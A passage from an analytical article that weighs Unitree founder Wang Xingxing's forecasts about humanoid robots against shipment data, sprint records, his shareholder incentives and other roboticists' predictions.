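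Changing a forecast because of new evidence is reasonable, and GPT-6 did handle planning and navigation that earlier systems could not. But in the same remarks Wang said that generalisation and efficiency still had to improve before robots could work on a large scale, and that this would very likely happen in "the next few years". Since his test almost entirely measures generalisation, this vaguer estimate may be more reliable.

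Wang's confession that he underestimated AI also needs some qualification. In an April 2024 interview, translated in ChinaTalk's *Unitree CEO on China's Robot Revolution*, he called it a common misconception that language models like ChatGPT could be applied directly to robots. He did underestimate AI there, but in the same interview he expected some company to have a fairly general AI model for robots by the end of 2025, which was too optimistic. He seems to have been wrong about both which kind of AI would help and how soon.

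Wang's forecasts of the "ChatGPT moment" have shifted, but they overlap more than the headlines suggest. August 2028 falls within the fast case of every dated forecast except the one from December 2025. None of the forecasts has failed yet. The earliest date in the August 2025 forecast has passed and the earliest in the December 2025 forecast has just arrived, but both ranges extend at least another year.

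### Forecasts that can be checked

Several of Wang's other forecasts have already come due or nearly so.

| Forecast | Made in | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A fairly general robot model by the end of 2025 | April 2024 | Missed |
| Robots able to fight in matches in one or two years | Early 2025 | A few months |
| 100 metres in under 10 seconds, and faster than Bolt, by mid-2026 | March 2026 | Less than two months late |
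| A half marathon in under an hour | March 2026 | 50 minutes 26 seconds in April |
| 10,000 to 20,000 Unitree humanoids shipped in 2026 | February 2026 | On course for the lower end |
| Several thousand Unitree humanoids, perhaps 10,000, working in real surroundings by the end of 2026 | March 2026 | Unlikely |

The first forecast missed, by Wang's own account: in August 2025 he said nobody had solved the problem, and in February 2026 he still listed weak generalisation as an obstacle. He had hedged it, though, telling his interviewer that the model might take three to five years because breakthroughs depend partly on luck. In 2025 he also told People's Daily that six months earlier he would not have believed fighting robots could be ready so soon. People controlled those robots, so the progress was mostly in movement and balance.

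Unitree shipped 5,900 humanoids in the first half of 2026, according to Gasgoo's *Unitree Robotics rolls out around 18,000 humanoid robots to date* (2026). The 18,000 in that headline is the number Unitree had built since 2023, so it doesn't mean the company had nearly reached the upper target in Wang's shipment forecast by August.

The evidence for the third quarter is only indirect. Yicai's *Unitree Drops as Profit Shrinks 17%, R&D Expenses Surge 250%* (2026) gives revenue of 665 million yuan for the quarter, compared with about 1,150 million for the first half. If humanoid shipments grew in proportion to revenue, Unitree shipped about 3,400 in the quarter and 9,300 by the end of September. The same number in the fourth quarter would bring the year's total to about 12,700. The true figure could be higher if Unitree sold more of its cheaper models.

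Market estimates fit this reasonably well. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *China's humanoid robot makers explained* (2026) cites Counterpoint Research, which counted more than 16,000 humanoids shipped worldwide in the third quarter, about three-quarters of them by AgiBot, Unitree and UBTECH. AgiBot had 43.1 per cent of the market in the first half, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). If it kept that share, Unitree and UBTECH shipped about 5,100 between them, which could include 3,400 from Unitree. The upper target of 20,000 looks unattainable, since Unitree would have had to ship 14,100 in the second half, nearly as many as all makers worldwide shipped in the third quarter.

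Wang had better information about shipments than about almost anything else he forecast, because his company takes the orders and runs the factory. Even so, the top of his forecast range for shipments was twice the bottom.

Wang's forecast for working robots will probably turn out to be wrong. In October he said that Unitree and other makers were still running pilot projects in factories, and China Daily reported that his company had not yet deployed its robots on a large scale. To meet the forecast, Unitree would have to put thousands of robots to work in the last weeks of the year.

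Six forecasts are too few to score Wang's accuracy reliably, and journalists tend to report the striking ones. Still, his forecasts about robots running and fighting were good, while those about general-purpose software and robots doing jobs were poor.

### Why a sprint is easier to forecast

Anyone can track progress in sprinting with one number, speed. In March 2026 a forecaster could see that the best published speed had more than doubled in six months, and could estimate how much faster a robot would have to run to beat Bolt. Nobody has published a similar series of measurements for household tasks, so it is hard to tell whether robots are most of the way to Wang's 80 per cent or have barely started.

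Teams also knew months ahead when the World Humanoid Robot Games would take place and what time they had to beat, so they could build and train a robot specifically for the sprint. A good test of general ability has to prevent this kind of preparation by keeping the tasks and rooms secret until the robot arrives.

A record needs only one success, whereas general ability needs success nearly every time. Suppose 40 robots enter a sprint and each has only a 5 per cent chance of beating Bolt's time. If their chances are independent, the probability that at least one does it is

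1 − 0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 0.87

A forecaster can be right about a record even when almost every robot is still too slow. A household robot that succeeded at 5 per cent of its chores would be useless, and 39 more like it wouldn't help. The record would also still stand if the robot hit a wall after setting it, whereas a household robot that broke a dish after washing it would have failed.

Wang knew within about five months how his sprint forecast had turned out. His forecasts of the "ChatGPT moment" take years to check, and he has replaced each one long before its time range ended, so he has had little chance to learn from his errors.

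### Does Wang have a reason to exaggerate?

Wang is Unitree's controlling shareholder, so he gains if investors believe that capable robots are close. Unitree was already preparing its share sale when he made the sprint forecast. The shares closed 460 per cent above the issue price of 150.80 yuan on 19 August, their first day of trading.

The share price depends heavily on that belief. On 26 October Unitree was worth 465 times its profits over the previous year, while the industry average was 38.5 times, according to 张 (2026), in *7个交易日股价涨超65%！宇树科技市值重回2700亿元，盘后紧急提示，人形机器人尚处商业化早期*. If the share price stayed the same, profits would have to grow about twelvefold to bring the ratio down to the average, and selling more robots to laboratories is unlikely to produce that much growth.

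But the timing of Wang's forecasts doesn't fit a simple attempt to talk up Unitree's shares. He gave his most cautious forecast, which allowed ten years in the slow case, on 20 August, the day after the listing, as the shares fell about 19 per cent. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that Wang also admitted to the shortcomings of Unitree's robots in the same speech.

The October revision looks more convenient. Wang gave it when the shares had fallen by about half from their first-day close. They fell for three more days, to a low of 404 yuan, and then rose 66 per cent in seven trading days. In the middle of that rise, on 22 October, he demonstrated GPT-6 on a robot, and the next day the shares rose by the daily limit of 20 per cent. But they had already risen 16 per cent on 19 October, so the demonstration can't explain the whole rise. Unitree said that neither Wang nor its other directors and executives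 had traded its shares on the three days of most unusual movement.

Unitree also warned investors on 26 October that the humanoid industry was at an early stage and that the company's shares could fall if robots spread more slowly than people hoped. Listed companies have to publish such warnings, so this is weaker evidence of caution than Wang's speeches, where he mentioned ten years by choice.

Unitree's spending is harder to dismiss. Yicai reported that the company's research costs rose by 250 per cent in the third quarter, mainly because of AI models and computing, while its profit fell by 17 per cent. Unitree also plans a factory that could make 75,000 humanoids a year, about six times its likely shipments in 2026. This suggests that Wang believes general-purpose robots are coming, though much of the money came from the new shareholders.

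Wang oversees Unitree's technology and sees the failed tests that companies leave out of their videos, so he is well placed to judge how fast a robot will run in six months or how often it drops things now. But the October forecast depends on GPT-7, another company's unreleased product, and he has no obvious advantage in predicting its abilities over anyone else who follows AI closely.

Wide ranges make Wang's forecasts harder to prove wrong and easier to quote selectively. In one speech, he said robots' "ChatGPT moment" was "two to ten years" away. The Next Web titled its article about the speech *Unitree's founder says robots are nearing a 'ChatGPT moment'*, while Quiroz-Gutierrez's article described robots as "still years from" it. Both descriptions are fair because the range includes both a near breakthrough and a distant one.

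### What do other roboticists expect?

Galbot's founder, Wang He, expects the industry to reach its "ChatGPT moment" in 2028, 中国电子报 reported. He spoke at the same conference as Wang Xingxing in August 2026, and his date is at the early end of Wang Xingxing's fast case. Their agreement is only modest support, because both founders sell robots and follow the same research.

Xiang Shaoqing, a co-founder of the robotics company Sharpa, set a nearer and easier goal when he appeared with Wang Xingxing in Shanghai in October. He wants a business to be able to use a robot after collecting a small amount of data and training it briefly, as 胡 reported, while Wang's test allows no such training. One of Sharpa's robots already makes ice cream in a Shanghai shop by following a set sequence of steps, and the company plans to put 30,000 into restaurants, shops and hotels. When Xiang talked about robots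 in ordinary homes, he used ten years as his example.

Wang Jian, the director of the research institute Zhejiang Lab, gave the most detached view on that panel, as he was not there to sell robots. He gave no date and said that the field was still at an early stage, that robots had not settled into a mature form, and that it was too soon even to debate where their computing should take place. In his view, a better language model would also not solve the problem that individual manufacturers do not share the industrial data robots could learn from. He asked the companies at the fair to share it.
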